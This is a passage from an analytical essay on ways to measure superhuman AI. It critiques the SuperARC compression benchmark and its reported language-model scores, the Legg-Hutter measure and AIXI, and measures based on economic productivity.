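Genewein and colleagues suggest compression as one way to measure superhuman systems, and they name SuperARC as an example. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC* (2026), asked language models for formulas that reproduce short sequences of zeros and ones. This is a simpler task than the log-loss test just described. A formula that merely prints the sequence is correct, but it contains no insight, so the score gives it much less weight:

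score = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the system found a real formula, ρ₂ the share for which it only listed the positions of the ones, and ρ₃ the share that it simply copied. The factors δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ run from 0 to 1 and are higher if the formulas are simpler than the sequences they reproduce. Some of the results were:

| System | Real formula | List of positions | Copy | Wrong | Score |
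|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at abstraction even as their scores on human-centred tests have improved. The results support this only weakly. ChatGPT-4.5 scored highest of the language models without finding a single real formula, while Claude 3.5 found a few and ranked lower. A model gets 0.008 for copying the sequence but nothing for trying to find a rule and failing. The newest models may have tried to find rules instead of copying, since ChatGPT-5.2 could almost certainly copy a short string of digits if asked.

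The models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorization, since famous sequences such as the primes are common in training data. They recommend using only zeros and ones, which is a reasonable precaution, but many systems then score zero. As a result, the test separates ChatGPT-5 from ChatGPT-5.2 no better than one that both have saturated.

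SuperARC can only approximate its complexity measure, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a sequence. It looks up short blocks in a precomputed table of small programs and combines them with ordinary statistics for longer stretches. The result depends on the block size, and the approximation may miss a rule that spans several blocks. The same method is also the reference system, which gets a perfect score by design. The mathematical argument for compression tests is sound, but SuperARC hasn't yet shown that such a test can rank strong AI systems.

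### The ideal behind compression tests

A system that predicts a sequence can't affect it. The Legg-Hutter score extends the same idea to systems that act. It adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It considers every program that could explain what it has seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

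Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will finish running. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the upper end of a scale that real systems can approach. They note that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, but that AIXI must eventually win as the set of tasks broadens, if both learn from the same data.

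The main objection to the score also comes from that breadth. Suppose a simple game takes 50 bits to describe and a realistic hospital takes a million. The game's weight is then 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁵⁰ times the hospital's, so skill at medicine has practically no effect on the score, and a system that is an excellent doctor could score almost the same as one that is useless at medicine.

The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment. In a language that takes 100 more bits to describe chess, its weight is 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller. Switching languages changes the length of any environment's shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits. That bound is enough for many theorems, but a practical test needs definite weights.

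Defenders can reply that the score measures the ability to learn, and that an agent that learns well in every simple environment is likely to learn medicine too. This argument is plausible for agents close to AIXI but much weaker for real systems, which can be very good at one thing and poor at another.

Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the tasks to those of present and future human interest, or giving such tasks more weight. A strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. It would also make the measure depend on human judgment again, since someone has to decide which tasks are of human interest. But that person would not have to solve the tasks, so the test could still work far above human level.

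### Measuring AI by its economic effects

Genewein and colleagues list gains in economic productivity and resource efficiency among the indirect ways to measure superhuman systems. Money already reflects what people care about, productivity has no maximum score, and people can count the savings from a cheaper way to make steel without understanding how a system found it. They also mention "economic compression", in which AI achieves a century of ordinary growth in ten years. If ordinary growth is 2% a year, that would require growth of about 22% a year.

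But economic results can change a great deal when ability does not. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to 13 each year since 2023. If a developer cuts a system's price to a tenth and customers use it five times as much, the developer's revenue halves, even though the system is just as capable and does more work.

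Economic growth can also speed up without any improvement in what the best AI systems can do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold each year if current trends continue. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 or less in six years. Companies could automate far more work, and the economy could grow much faster. A forecaster who inferred ability from growth would wrongly conclude that the best systems had improved.

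Regulation and adoption have similar effects. If two systems diagnose equally well but only one is licensed, hospitals will pay for that one. A system may also earn more because its developer has better salespeople or because customers already use its other products.

Economic measures have no formal ceiling, but they can hide large differences in ability when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, eight of which are trials on patients. If one AI system does the other two years of work in two months and a far more capable one does it in a day, they finish the project only about two months apart. Even a perfect system could save no more than two years.

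A company could remove some of these influences by randomly assigning similar teams to two systems at the same price and comparing their output. Both systems would then operate under the same rules and serve the same customers. The company would learn which system is more useful for its own work, but only as fast as that work produces results.
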